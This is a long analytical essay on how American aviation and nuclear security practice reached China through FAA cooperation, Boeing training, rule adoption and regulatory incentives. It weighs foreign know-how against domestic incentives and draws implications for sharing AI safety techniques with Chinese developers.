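# How nuclear and aviation safety practice reached China, and what it implies for sharing AI safety techniques

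## The question and the two explanations

Since the 1980s, American regulators, aircraft makers and national laboratories have passed safety practices to China in civil aviation, nuclear power, and the protection of nuclear material against theft and sabotage. They trained pilots and air traffic controllers, worked with Chinese officials on new rules, and helped build a training centre for nuclear security staff outside Beijing. In the 1990s, Chinese airlines were reputed to be among the most dangerous in the world. By the late 2000s, their fatal-accident rates were lower than those of European and American carriers, according to Brandon Fuller's *China's Air Safety Overhaul*, a short history for New York University's Marron Institute. China's nuclear power plants have run without a major accident.

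It is unclear how much of this record is due to foreign help. The question matters now because Western AI developers have to decide whether to share their safety methods with Chinese developers.

Many analysts would not have predicted such a record, and some expect the next great technological accident to happen in China. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, opened with the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which they blamed on a failure of simple safety measures and an authoritarian government's bungling of the crisis. They wrote that the danger of AI accidents "is most severe in China". In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley gave Joe Webster three reasons: a loose safety culture in which the promise of a technology nearly always outweighs the risk,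 a long history of mishandled crises, and "state-induced disaster amnesia", meaning that the state suppresses the memory of accidents to avoid a public backlash. Drexel pointed to the scientist He Jiankui, who edited the genes of human embryos, and to the early handling of COVID. Kelley added that the authorities had harassed, detained and discredited people who raised the alarm over SARS in 2002 and over HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s.

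Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, set out the general theory behind such forecasts in an interview with AI2050, a research fellowship programme. Scholars associate good governance of dangerous technology with strong democratic institutions, a free press and a civil society able to expose violations that companies or governments want to hide. Chernobyl happened in an authoritarian state and the Bhopal chemical disaster in a developing economy, and China is both. Yet Ding found that China "often leads the world" on measures of safety in civil aviation and nuclear power. The US aviation regulator even held up China as the model when it was trying to help India improve.

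Drexel and Kelley draw their cases from gene editing and epidemic disease, while Ding's come from industries with foreign customers, foreign suppliers and decades of international rules. Both sides could be right about their own cases. The nuclear record is weaker evidence than the aviation record, because airlines fly millions of times a year and a country runs dozens of reactors at most, so a long run without a serious nuclear accident may be partly luck. Still, any theory that Chinese institutions cannot manage dangerous technology has to explain the airlines' safety record.

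### Know-how or incentives

One explanation is that China lacked know-how and foreigners supplied it. The other is that people in China knew enough, or could easily have found out, but had little reason to act until their incentives changed.

Driving has examples of both. Someone from a warm country who skids on the first icy road of the winter lacks know-how, and an hour with an instructor on a skid pan will help more than any fine. Someone who speeds past a school every morning already knows the limit, and needs a camera and the prospect of losing their licence rather than another lesson.

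Know-how here means knowledge of how to make something safer. Some of it is written in rules, manuals and computer code, and some is held by people as judgement, habit and craft. Tacit knowledge is the part that nobody can write down and that people learn only by working together. For example, a new aircraft inspector can read the checklist in an afternoon, but learning which items a tired mechanic is likely to have skipped takes years of working beside someone who already knows.

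People who took part in the exchanges tend to stress know-how. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that when nuclear cooperation began in the 1970s, the United States was pre-eminent and China was "a latecomer in all and eager to learn". The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the magazine of the American diplomats' association, carried a similar judgement, that China had "benefited immensely" from American cooperation on nuclear technology, safety and security. These witnesses are well informed, but they saw what was taught much more closely than what led their Chinese counterparts to use it.

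Incentives are what an organisation or an official gains by being safe and loses by being unsafe, such as market access, a post, a licence or a reputation. Ding gave AI2050 an example from Chinese aviation. Airlines improve by learning from small failures, which requires staff to report them, and American practice encourages reports by protecting the people who make them. In China, staff feared punishment for reporting a problem or a colleague's skipped procedure. According to Ding's early interviews, the remedy was to punish people more heavily for failing to report a mistake than for making one. Reporting became rigorous. Mechanics already knew how to spot a missing bolt, but the idea that an airline should want such reports is a piece of know-how, so even this case is mixed.

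Regulatory authority bears on both explanations. It consists of the power and resources to refuse, delay, ground or punish, and the freedom to use that power even when doing so conflicts with growth targets. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covers power and resources. *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023) lists mandate, enforcement authority and resources among a regulator's needs, and *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface* (2021) repeats an older rule that adds competence. Freedom is harder to legislate for, since a regulator can have all of these on paper and still give way when a ministry wants more flights or reactors. A regulator with real authority gives airlines an incentive to operate safely, but its own staff need know-how to judge which aircraft to ground.

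The two explanations also do not divide neatly into foreign know-how and Chinese incentives, because some incentives came from abroad. The American regulator could bar Chinese airlines from landing in the United States, and Fuller reports that Chinese authorities welcomed its advice partly because they knew this. The helpers had incentives too. Boeing and Airbus offered free training because crashes would eventually have slowed the growth of a market where they hoped to sell aircraft.

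A third possibility is that know-how and incentives are each useless without the other. A fine for skidding does not teach a driver to steer on ice, and a driver who knows how may still take the bend too fast if nothing deters him. If so, it makes little sense to ask which contributed more. It is more useful to ask which was missing at a given moment, because supplying more of the one already present would have achieved nothing.

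Fuller's account fits this third view best. Foreign firms and regulators began advising the Chinese in the mid-1990s, offering free courses for pilots and controllers and helping to rewrite the rule book, but crash rates stayed high for the rest of the decade. In 2002 the leadership appointed Yang Yuanyuan as head of civil aviation. He had to meet safety goals to keep his post, and he could shut down airlines and fire ineffective regulators. He used those powers to bring in more foreign expertise than before. So foreign help had disappointing results when no regulator had this authority, and the regulator who received it sought more help. This is one brief history that relies on a 2007 newspaper report, and supporters of either simple explanation can find evidence in it.

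### The institutions, and two meanings of protection

Two regulators appear throughout the aviation history. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) regulates Chinese aviation. Until the late 1980s it also ran the airlines, so it was responsible for checking its own operations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation safety in the United States and, among other things, decides which countries' airlines may fly there.

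The third institution, the US–China Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security ("the Center of Excellence"), is a training and testing site in Beijing's Fangshan district. Presidents Obama and Hu agreed in January 2011 to build it together, according to Simon Thorpe of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. It opened in March 2016 under a Chinese state body, the State Nuclear Security Technology Center. Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016) reported that it could train about 2,000 people a year from China and other countries in the region.

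The word "security" in its name matters because nuclear security is different from nuclear safety. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at nuclear facilities, while nuclear security means preventing theft, sabotage and unauthorised access to nuclear material and facilities. Both exist to protect people from radiation, and some measures serve both. For example, the thick containment building around a reactor holds radioactive material in after an accident and keeps attackers out. But an IAEA expert group explained in *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) that safety specialists worry about unintended events, such as earthquakes, broken pipes and staff following the wrong procedure, while security specialists face people who act deliberately and try to get round whatever protection they find.

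The two aims can conflict. Barriers that slow an intruder also slow an engineer trying to reach a failed pump, and an attack may close off rooms that staff need to reach for safety reasons. The two also differ on sharing information. According to the IAEA's 2023 guidance, openness is sometimes vital for safety, whereas "the opposite is true for nuclear security".

That last difference affects what one country can teach another. An operator who describes a near-accident to foreign colleagues suffers some embarrassment, but one who describes gaps in a guard rota gives away information an attacker could use, so each side in a security exchange shares less and asks for less. The difference also makes results harder to measure. Accidents, at least large ones, tend to come to light, so analysts can count them before and after a programme of help. When no theft occurs, no one can be sure whether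 training, luck or a lack of attempts explains it. This is the main reason the effect of the Center of Excellence is so much harder to judge than the effect of help to the airlines.

### Four tests

Four comparisons can provide some of the evidence that a controlled experiment would have provided if half of China's airlines had received help and the other half new incentives.

| Test | If know-how was what China lacked | If incentives were what China lacked | If each needed the other |
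|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: did results follow the help or the change in incentives? | Results follow the help, after a delay for learning | Results follow the change in incentives, however early the help came | Results follow whichever arrived last |
| Same help, different incentives | Similar gains everywhere | Gains only where incentives are strong | Gains only where incentives are strong |
| Same incentives, no help | Little or no gain | Gains anyway | Little or no gain |
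| Persistence after the help ended | Gains last as long as the trained people and the rules they use | Gains last as long as the incentives | Gains fade once either one goes |

Timing is the easiest test to apply, but also the easiest to get wrong. Training works slowly, and a co-pilot who took a course in 1996 might command an aircraft ten years later, so early help could still be the cause of a late improvement. Crashes are also rare enough that two bad years can look like a trend. In China, the regulator's powers, the pressure on its head and the volume of foreign help all rose together after 2002, which makes it hard to separate their effects by timing.

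The second and third tests have to be used together. Suppose two countries receive the same training and only the one with a strong regulator improves. That would be evidence that know-how alone is not enough, but it would not show whether the training mattered at all. To find out, we would need a country or industry with strong incentives and no foreign teachers. Clean cases are scarce because governments that badly want safer airlines or reactors usually ask for help, and because countries also differ in wealth, traffic and much else.

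Recent political tensions have made it possible to test whether the gains from cooperation last. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wrote in 2026 that strategic competition had derailed official engagement between China and the United States on nuclear security, although Chinese and American experts met at the Center of Excellence that July for unofficial talks. If the Chinese side keeps up what it learned without American officials present, the gains did not depend on continuing contact. Written rules should survive such a break fairly well, but tacit knowledge is more fragile because it is lost when the people who hold it leave, unless they have trained successors. A site staying open is only weak evidence that the gains have lasted, since courses can continue while standards at the plants slip.

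### What depends on the answer

AI safety techniques are methods for testing, training, monitoring and securing AI systems so that they do not cause serious harm. A Western laboratory that shares one with a Chinese developer may make a dangerous accident less likely, which benefits everyone the accident could harm. American nuclear laboratories reasoned this way about the Center of Excellence. Nick Winowich, an engineer at one of them, said in Sandia National Laboratories' *Chinese nuclear security center opens with help from Sandia Labs*, "It's in our national interest that everybody's nuclear materials are secure." But the shared technique may also make a rival's AI system more capable, an effect called capability spillover.

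If Chinese airlines mainly lacked know-how, and Chinese AI developers are in the same position, sharing techniques could improve safety a good deal and might be worth some spillover. If incentives were what made the airlines safer, developers will leave the shared techniques unused while the spillover still happens, and the effort would be better spent on giving them a reason to be careful. If know-how and incentives are both needed, sharing helps only where developers already have that reason or get it along with the technique. Drexel and Kelley's diagnosis is mostly about incentives, and their advice matches it. They told Webster that Western governments should build international norms, monitor dangerous work in Chinese laboratories and limit access to advanced chips, but did not recommend sharing techniques with Chinese developers.

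China may not lack the know-how, either. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes a Chinese AI safety network with its hub at Tsinghua University, which produces much of the country's safety research. Two of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, already evaluate AI systems for risky properties. Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, has come across groups working on how to determine whether a model can lie to its users. Chinese developers can read published methods as easily as anyone else. They might still need tacit knowledge from abroad and a reason at home to let a bad test result delay a release.

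## How American rules, training and inspectors reached Chinese aviation

American help to Chinese aviation regulators began with a five-week course in 1982. The United States and China had restored diplomatic relations three years earlier, and in January 1981 a Chinese Boeing 747 landed in San Francisco, restarting air service after more than thirty years. The head of the FAA then invited a CAAC delegation to learn how his agency judges airworthiness, meaning whether an aircraft's design and condition make it safe to fly. In *Celebrating a History of Excellence*, FAA historian Theresa Kraus (2010) traced what followed through the agency's archives. Her account is a friendly in-house history, detailed on dates, signatures and grants, but she says little about whether the help made flying safer.

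After the course, the FAA offered to help China write airworthiness regulations, with China reimbursing the cost. Chinese officials preferred to sign a general agreement first and settle the details later. In 1984 the CAAC's director, Hu Yizhou, confirmed that the CAAC would take on the duties of an FAA-type regulator. He also invited American maintenance experts to assess the facilities and staff that serviced the CAAC's 747s.

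In May 1985 Donald Engen became the first FAA head to visit China. He wrote openly in his diary of the trip, published in *FAA World* (1985), the agency's staff magazine, that the FAA hoped China would adopt American standards and buy American equipment and services. Shortly before his visit, an FAA team had gone to advise on a new airport at Shenzhen. A State Department programme for helping American firms compete abroad paid for the team's trip, and the Chinese then chose an American firm to do the feasibility study.

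At Beijing airport, Engen's party toured a hangar big enough for a 747. It had no FAA certificate, but staff there were already recording all maintenance on translated copies of FAA forms, which they could do without a treaty. The certificate was harder to get, and one of Engen's colleagues promised to help with the application.

### The 1986 agreement and its annexes

In March 1986 Engen and Hu signed a five-year agreement on technical cooperation. The two agencies would add an annex for each project, normally by correspondence, so they could take up a new subject without renegotiating the agreement. Under the first annex, FAA inspectors oversaw production of the MD-80 airliners that McDonnell Douglas was assembling with a Chinese partner in Shanghai. An annex on airworthiness training followed in 1987. The 1988 annexes covered training air traffic controllers, planning the air traffic system,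 supply support and evaluating flight simulators. In 1994 the agencies extended the agreement indefinitely and added an annex for sending FAA staff to China on temporary duty.

Meanwhile, between 1987 and 1991, the CAAC stopped running its airlines day to day and became a regulator, which Kraus says was modelled on the FAA. Six airlines took over the flying, and the CAAC had to learn its new job as the number of airlines grew to forty by 1994. In December 1993 the FAA opened a liaison office in Beijing, where Chinese officials could consult the American regulator.

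Some American safety practice reached China through product certification. Under a 1991 agreement the FAA could accept certain aircraft and parts made in China, and the next year the Harbin aircraft company applied for American certification of its small Y-12 aeroplane. Harbin modified the design to meet American requirements and got its certificate in March 1995. Harbin was dealing with American regulators but also wanted to sell the aircraft abroad, so this case does not show how much know-how mattered apart from incentives.

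In March 1997 the FAA and the CAAC released a joint safety review of China's aviation system. The reviewers concluded that the CAAC met international standards for safety oversight but would need more resources to keep up with the industry's growth. If they were right, China had an adequate oversight system on paper five years before the crashes of 2002, but by then was short of the means to apply it. However, both agencies had reasons to want a favorable review, and a regulator can meet oversight standards while pilots ignore its rules.

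### Boeing's courses and the new rule book

Aircraft makers moved faster than governments. In June 1994 a China Northwest Airlines jet crashed minutes after leaving Xi'an, killing all 160 people on board. Little more than a week later, Boeing offered hundreds of Chinese air traffic controllers and airline employees free training in managing safety, and for a time it also let Chinese pilots use flight simulators for free. This account comes from *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record* (Pasztor, 2007), the Wall Street Journal article behind Fuller's short history. The aircraft was a Russian-built Tupolev, so Boeing's interest was in future sales rather than in defending its own product.

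Boeing and Airbus later set up permanent pilot training programmes in China, and foreign experts came to train mechanics. Airbus and French aviation colleges made separate agreements to train Chinese safety managers.

Boeing, and later the FAA, also helped China rewrite its aviation regulations. Chet Ekstrand, a Boeing safety expert who worked on the project, told Pasztor that the advisers had to argue for solutions while giving the Chinese time to compare the options and decide for themselves. He said he and his colleagues never produced a document and announced that it was the plan. This was partly to avoid offending their hosts. It probably also had a practical advantage, because an official who has argued through the alternatives can explain to an airline why a rule exists and judge whether a request for an exemption is reasonable. Ma Tao, China's representative to the International Civil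 Aviation Organization, told Pasztor that good regulation takes well-trained people who can adapt rules to Chinese conditions and impose them.

Ekstrand also marvelled at how candidly the Chinese described their shortcomings to outsiders. Without that candour, the advisers would have had to guess which problems the new rules should solve.

The Chinese kept much of the American numbering. In the United States, Part 121 of the aviation regulations governs airlines and Part 25 governs the design of large aircraft. The Chinese equivalents are CCAR-121 and CCAR-25. Aviation Week's *China To Adopt FAA-Type Training Regulations* reported that the new airline rules would "parallel FAA Part 121". By the end of 2006, the CAAC counted 111 rules in force across civil aviation.

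### One rule in two countries

The FAA adopted what pilots call the "sterile cockpit" rule in 1981 after dozens of accidents in which crews were distracted by things unrelated to flying, according to The Airline Pilots, a website for the profession. Crews had forgotten, for example, to set the flaps before take-off or lower the landing gear. The rule bars airlines from asking pilots to do anything during a critical phase of flight that the safe operation of the aircraft does not require. The eCFR's *Flight crewmember duties* gives examples: ordering galley supplies, confirming passengers' connections, promoting the airline or pointing out sights over the loudspeaker, and filling out payroll records.

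China's version is Article 121.539 of the Ministry of Transport's rules for certifying large-aircraft carriers (2024). It contains the same prohibition and lists the same examples in the same order, except that it replaces the payroll with company reports and records unrelated to the flight. Two regulators working separately are very unlikely to have written such similar lists.

Unlike the American rule, the Chinese article extends the ban to cabin crew, who may not take on tasks unrelated to safety during the critical phases. The American rule defines these phases as taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet above sea level, except cruising. The Chinese rule measures the 10,000 feet from the elevation of the airport instead.

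China has good reason to measure height from the airport. Jiuzhaigou airport, in the mountains of western China, stands at about 11,000 feet, so an aircraft descending towards it never drops below 10,000 feet above sea level. Under the American wording, its pilots could chat until the landing itself began. The approach is one of the most demanding in the country, and Pasztor describes it as winding through a series of valleys. Whoever changed the reference point seems to have understood the rule's purpose.

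Copying a rule's text leaves out much of the guidance that explains it. Another pair of rules makes the captain and the flight dispatcher, an airline employee on the ground who plans and follows each flight, jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing it. The wording of the FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) is close to that of China's Article 121.531, but American dispatchers also work with guidance that has developed around the rule. The FAA's advisory circular *AC 120-101* explains joint responsibility by referring to an accident investigation. The investigators had recommended that the FAA instruct airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule.

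In 2010 the FAA also answered a man who had asked by letter whether a dispatcher may declare an emergency only when the captain is out of contact. A Chinese dispatcher could reasonably ask the same question, because China's Article 121.556 ties the dispatcher's duty to declare an emergency to that circumstance. The FAA's answer has no force in China, so the CAAC would have to work out its own.

Chinese officials could read the guidance and legal letters, but getting people to act on the rule is harder. Joint responsibility protects passengers only if a dispatcher in an office will tell a senior captain that the flight should not go. Dispatchers learn from colleagues and managers how to do that and whether the company will back them. There is a similar gap between rules and practice in how airlines handle mistakes. The 2024 Chinese rules require airlines to run a "non-punitive" programme for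 analysing flight data, while Ding's earlier interviews described an industry that threatened staff to make them report errors.

### Training the managers

By the 2000s, much of the American training covered how to run an aviation system. In April 2004 the FAA, the US Trade and Development Agency and a group of American companies launched the US–China Aviation Cooperation Program. Its ten founding members included Boeing, General Electric, Honeywell, United Airlines and UPS, and by 2010 it had 42 industry partners. The Trade and Development Agency exists partly to promote American exports, and its grants to the CAAC paid for most of the projects Kraus lists.

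| Grant | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $500,000 | Starting the programme |
| October 2005 | $1.266 million | American experts' help with new aircraft certification procedures; the first executive course, for 35 Chinese managers |
| 2006 | $1.689 million | Help with overseeing and certifying the ARJ21 regional jet; air traffic flow management; a second executive course; developing regional and general aviation |
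| June 2008 | Not given | A third executive course; general aviation; training for supervisors of air traffic controllers |
| 2009 | Not given | A fourth executive course; training for air traffic managers; greener practices at airports |
| April 2010 | Not given | A fifth executive course; a second course for 24 air traffic managers; a seminar on traffic flow |

The three grants with known amounts total about $3.5 million, less than the price of a single airliner. American companies also contributed staff time and places to train, but Kraus does not estimate their value.

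The money paid for the second executive course, in 2007. Participants spent two weeks in China and twelve in the United States, studying leadership, strategic planning, project management and air traffic management. Pasztor reports that the exchange included stints with major airlines and aircraft manufacturers. Three months inside American companies and agencies also let Chinese managers see how people there handle a delayed project or a disagreement between engineers and schedulers, which is hard to learn from a handbook, and gave them contacts to call afterwards.

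The American side described the programme as both trade promotion and safety work. At the launch, Jeffrey Shane, a senior official at the Department of Transportation, said it would raise awareness of American technology and standards and increase job growth and trade. A later announcement, in AviationPros' *U.S., China Sign Aviation Cooperation Agreement*, tied the programme's importance to China's future purchases of American aviation products. American taxpayers and companies largely paid for these courses and expected commercial benefits in return.

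### Learning to certify an aircraft

Deciding whether a new aircraft design is safe takes different skills from checking that an airline follows its procedures. Before granting a type certificate, which approves a design, a regulator has to decide which tests or calculations would be convincing for each of hundreds of requirements. The CAAC had little experience of this with jets. The ARJ21, built by the state-owned manufacturer Comac, became the first Chinese jet to receive a type certificate, according to AviationPros' *ARJ21-700 Aircraft Obtains the First Type Certificate for Jets in China* (2014).

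The FAA relied most heavily on people at this stage. In March 2007 it placed certification staff in China alongside their counterparts. Shanghai had a test pilot, an electrical engineer and a mechanical systems engineer, and Beijing had a structures engineer and a manufacturing inspector. They watched tests, commented on the CAAC's test plans and trained its officials on the job. Planning an icing test takes more than knowing the requirement, and the test also needs the right weather. The ARJ21 team waited four years for its icing tests without any results, as Wang Wen (2015) reported in *Jet closer to market-entry clearance*.

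In September 2008 the FAA moved its certification engineers to other posts, and the Shanghai office stood empty until a single inspector arrived in February 2009. When that inspector went home in June 2010, only a locally hired employee remained. The FAA's five resident specialists had worked alongside officials for about eighteen months, and those officials' work on the ARJ21 would last another six years.

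### The liability clause

Cooperation nearly stopped over a liability clause. In 2008 the US Departments of State and Justice required every FAA technical assistance agreement to include a stricter version, under which the country receiving help would have to defend the US government against any claims arising from it and cover the cost. In March of that year China had also placed the CAAC, previously an independent ministry, under the new Ministry of Transport, and the FAA was unsure whether the CAAC could still sign international agreements.

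The State Department asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry in March 2009 and received no reply. In May the FAA warned the CAAC that without new wording by the end of June it would have to cancel the fourth executive course. In late June the Foreign Ministry answered a second letter by referring the Americans to the Ministry of Transport, which did not respond. On 7 July the FAA cancelled the course's opening workshop, due to start in Beijing in early August.

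Kraus's timeline shows a dispute about liability but none about safety. The CAAC objected to accepting the liability clause for everything the two agencies did together. It also explained that amending or replacing the 1986 agreement would need approval from the Foreign Ministry and the State Council, China's cabinet, which could take several years. American officials found two ways around this. First, they drafted an annex for a technical evaluation, which did not need the clause, and the CAAC signed it in 2009. Then the State Department agreed that the FAA could put the clause into individual annexes and leave the 1986 agreement unchanged. In April 2010, seven American officials spent a week in Beijing working out wording that both sides could accept. On 17 May the heads of the two agencies signed the first annex with the clause, which covered temporary duty assignments.

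By then the dispute had lasted about two years, and settling it had taken a visit by the FAA's head and a mention in a joint statement by Presidents Obama and Hu. Courses and resident advisers depended on signatures from ministries that had no particular interest in aviation, whereas China already had the written rules and needed no one's approval to use them. Because the interruption was short and some work continued through it, it gives little evidence of whether Chinese safety would have slipped without American help.

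### From the ARJ21 to the C919

The 2009 annex allowed the FAA, which had previously taught Chinese certifiers, to begin a "shadow" review of the CAAC's work on the ARJ21. The FAA (2018) describes a shadow certification as watching a foreign regulator certify an aircraft in its own country, to learn whether the FAA can rely on its judgement. Wang reports that American officials spot-checked 53 of more than 300 Chinese tests. They also assessed how well CAAC staff understood and applied American airworthiness standards.

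The CAAC gave the ARJ21 its Chinese certificate on 30 December 2014. The shadow review ended early in 2015 after disputes over technical and bureaucratic matters, without the result China had hoped for. People close to Comac told Siva Govindasamy and Matthew Miller of Reuters that the Americans had been too rigid and had delayed partly for political and economic reasons. A CAAC certification official and people close to the FAA said that the two agencies were still working to resolve the remaining issues. Outsiders cannot easily check either version. The effect at home was limited because Chinese airlines needed only the Chinese certificate, but abroad the jet could fly only in some Asian, African and South American countries that recognise the CAAC's approval.

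The 2005 US-China *Agreement for Promotion of Aviation Safety* allowed each country's regulator to accept the other's findings in a given field, but only after technical assessments had satisfied both that their standards and systems were close enough. For the airworthiness of aircraft and parts, that took twelve years, and the FAA announced the procedures in October 2017. Even then, the regulators did not accept each other's certificates automatically. The FAA's *Obtaining Certification Approval from China* refers applicants to lists of significant differences in standards and of areas that need "further technical confidence building".

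Comac encountered one such difference with its larger airliner, the C919. In 2018 its engineers were reconsidering the cockpit to meet an American requirement on human factors, meaning how a design affects the likelihood of pilot error. A person working closely with Comac told AIN, in *Comac C919 Stumbles on FAA Flight Deck Standards* (2018), that the FAA required this and the CAAC did not. If this single anonymous account was accurate, the Chinese rules, which closely followed the American ones elsewhere, lacked a requirement that mattered for the design of a whole cockpit.

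The C919's engines were easier to certify. A joint venture of GE and a French partner makes them, and American and European regulators certified them together in December 2016, according to GE Aerospace's *A LEAP forward*. The CAAC certified the complete aircraft in 2022, and it entered service in China the next year without an American certificate.

The official channel that remains in 2025 and 2026 is mostly procedural. AmCham China's page *U.S.-China Aviation Cooperation Program* lists regular airworthiness workshops with the CAAC and recommends membership to companies that want to enter the Chinese market. The FAA's *Country Specific Steps to Obtain China Type Certificate (TC)* (2025) guides American manufacturers through Chinese approval. The CAAC decides which requirements an American aircraft must meet and draws up the plan for checking compliance, while the FAA arranges the meetings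 and reviews the plan.

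## What gave Chinese airlines and officials a reason to comply

The Independent's *Out of China* reports that Hainan Airlines let unlicensed staff fly passenger jets in the early 1990s and that the Chinese authorities punished it. Its managers would have known without foreign training that pilots need licences. American rules and training could help an airline that was trying to be safe, but an airline that earned more by cutting corners on safety had little reason to try. Over the next fifteen years, the Chinese leadership, the CAAC and the FAA all changed what airlines and officials stood to lose if safety was poor.

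### Taking the airlines away from the regulator

While the CAAC ran the airlines, it lost money on every aircraft it grounded. It withdrew from daily control after 1987 as part of the extensive reform called for in China's 1986–1990 five-year plan, as Kraus notes. Air China, the flag carrier, gained some freedom to set its own policies, routes and fares but remained state-owned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Revamps State-Owned Air Carrier*. Airline managers were now responsible for their own profits, and the CAAC no longer lost money directly when it refused their requests.

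The airlines responded to the separation faster than the regulator did. Passenger volume grew by 30% in 1992, and some carriers hurried to expand and let their pilots fly overtime. The state-run China Daily, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* (1993), blamed this rush for a decline in professional standards, maintenance and flight control. *Air Disasters Prompt China To Look Abroad for Assistance* (1994), in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that smaller carriers bought or leased cheap Soviet-made aircraft, often with pilots included. Separation had removed the CAAC's conflict of interest, but it had also given dozens of airlines a reason to fly more, several years before they had a comparable incentive to improve safety.

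The CAAC also kept a stake in the airline business for another decade. It directly controlled ten airlines until the 2002 restructuring, when its head, Liu Jianfeng, oversaw their merger into three groups led by Air China, China Eastern and China Southern. The CAAC then gave up ownership of airlines and airports, according to FlightGlobal. The airlines' assets passed to another body under the State Council. The Chinese state therefore still owned the big carriers and appointed the head of the CAAC, who no longer had to worry about the carriers' profits.

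Anming Zhang, an economist at the University of British Columbia, thinks ownership reform did more for safety than this. In a 2007 presentation, *Aviation Policy and Performance in China*, he argued that commercially minded airlines have strong incentives of their own to be safe. He cited the rate of incidents (mishaps less serious than accidents), which fell from 1.60 per 10,000 flights in 1998 to 0.82 in 2000, when most of the airlines were listing on stock markets. The rate stayed near that level until 2005.

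The timing is suggestive, but in the same years traffic was growing more slowly and the CAAC had just made airlines install flight-data recorders. Incident counts also depend on reporting, and Chinese pilots had good reason not to report incidents. Zhang said in the same talk that managers of state-owned airports had little incentive to work hard, and the state was still the dominant owner of the airlines too. His figures show that something improved before Yang Yuanyuan took over the CAAC in 2002, so Yang's reforms cannot explain all of the improvement.

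### Access to the American market

After a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed in New York in 1990, American officials began examining how other countries supervised their airlines. In August 1992 the FAA set out formal procedures for what became its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme. A team checks whether a country's aviation authority meets the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel. The team assesses the authority, not individual airlines, so a well-run airline suffers if its regulator is weak. This gives the airline a reason to want a stronger regulator.

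The FAA kept the results confidential until September 1994, when it gave in to consumer groups and published them. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña barred airlines from nine Latin American and African countries from flying to or from the United States under their own countries' supervision, and put airlines from four more countries under heightened surveillance. China was on neither list because the FAA had not yet assessed it. Peña told reporters the assessment could be complete later that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety Concerns Lead U.S. to Bar Airlines of 9 Countries*.

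If China had failed the FAA's safety assessment, its airlines would probably have kept their existing flights to the United States but been barred from adding more. The FAA normally put a failing country in Category II, which carried those limits, if its airlines already flew there (Federal Register, 2000). Airlines from a country in the lower Category III could not start flying there at all. Air China already served San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York, so the likely penalty was a freeze on its growth there and a public finding against its government.

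Pasztor reports that Chinese officials knew the FAA was stepping up its assessments and were eager to avoid friction that might bring more bad publicity or lead Washington to restrict Chinese flights. Fuller adds that the authorities understood the FAA might press American airlines not to team up with Chinese partners that had poor safety records. Both accounts are American, and neither quotes a Chinese official on this point.

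The CAAC's actions fit their account. In late 1995 it began a thorough review of its own oversight, sent officials to the United States to discuss regulation, and invited an FAA team to inspect the Chinese system, according to FlightGlobal's *Winner* (1998), a profile of the vice-minister Shen Yuankang. An authority that expects an inspection has good reason to invite the inspectors early, but the CAAC may simply have wanted advice.

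The commercial threat was modest at first, since as late as 2007 Chinese airlines were not using all the flights to the United States that the two governments had agreed on. The embarrassment may have mattered more, because foreigners already had a dismal opinion of Chinese aviation. In early 1994 an association of airline passengers had told its members not to fly in China at all.

The rating applies only to flights to and from the United States and to partnerships with American airlines, but it still affected domestic safety. The CAAC also supervised the domestic flights that carried most of China's passengers, and it could not easily build a competent inspectorate for flights to the United States without also improving its oversight of domestic ones.

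The FAA's worldwide figures suggest that the pressure works. In its policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the agency said that two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed had deficiencies, whereas 90% of rated countries now meet the standards. This comparison somewhat overstates the programme's success, because since 2013 the FAA has dropped countries from the list when they have no flights to the United States and little contact with the agency.

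### Officials who could lose their posts

Chinese leaders were blaming officials by name, or nearly so, long before 2002. Jiang Zemin, the Communist Party leader, demanded better airline management in late 1991. Vice Premier Zhu Rongji said after a crash in Nanjing that tolerating the people and events responsible would be "a crime against the people", and the official press quoted him in 1993. The government dismissed its chief aviation regulator before the Xi'an crash in June 1994.

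His successor, Chen Guangyi, announced that the authorities had punished 120 people over flying accidents in 1993. Three pilots lost their jobs, and 68 had their licences suspended or downgraded. Chen also approved the disclosure of scores of near-accidents, including in-flight engine shutdowns and wingtips scraping the ground on landing. Six months after the Xi'an crash, the authorities charged five mechanics with botching a repair to the autopilot system.

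A regulator had lost his post, and pilots and mechanics had faced heavy penalties, years before Yang's appointment. The idea that someone must be punished for a crash therefore predated Yang, and whatever he added after 2002 went beyond it.

The 2002 change of leadership followed two crashes in less than a month. On 15 April an Air China Boeing 767 hit a hillside near Busan, South Korea, and on 7 May a China Northern jet crashed into the sea off Dalian. Industry sources told Flight International that the State Council then ordered the replacement of Liu Jianfeng. Liu was already preparing to retire, and the crashes seem to have hastened his departure. China Economic Review's *Official departs after another fatal crash* reported that he gave no reason except that the State Council had decided it, and that analysts took his departure as an acceptance of responsibility.

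Investigators later concluded that a passenger with several life-insurance policies had set fire to the Dalian aircraft, so Liu lost his post partly over a crime that his pilots and mechanics had nothing to do with. Leaders who judge officials by results don't need to work out who was at fault, and an official can't excuse himself by showing that the paperwork was in order. However, these leaders also reward and punish luck. Their officials gain from preventing crashes, which are impossible to hide, but may also gain from hiding smaller failures.

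Yang, then 51, was Liu's deputy. By Pasztor's summary, the leadership told him that China had to show it could meet world safety standards, or there would be another shake-up. China's leaders were thus judging a minister by whether the country could meet foreign standards.

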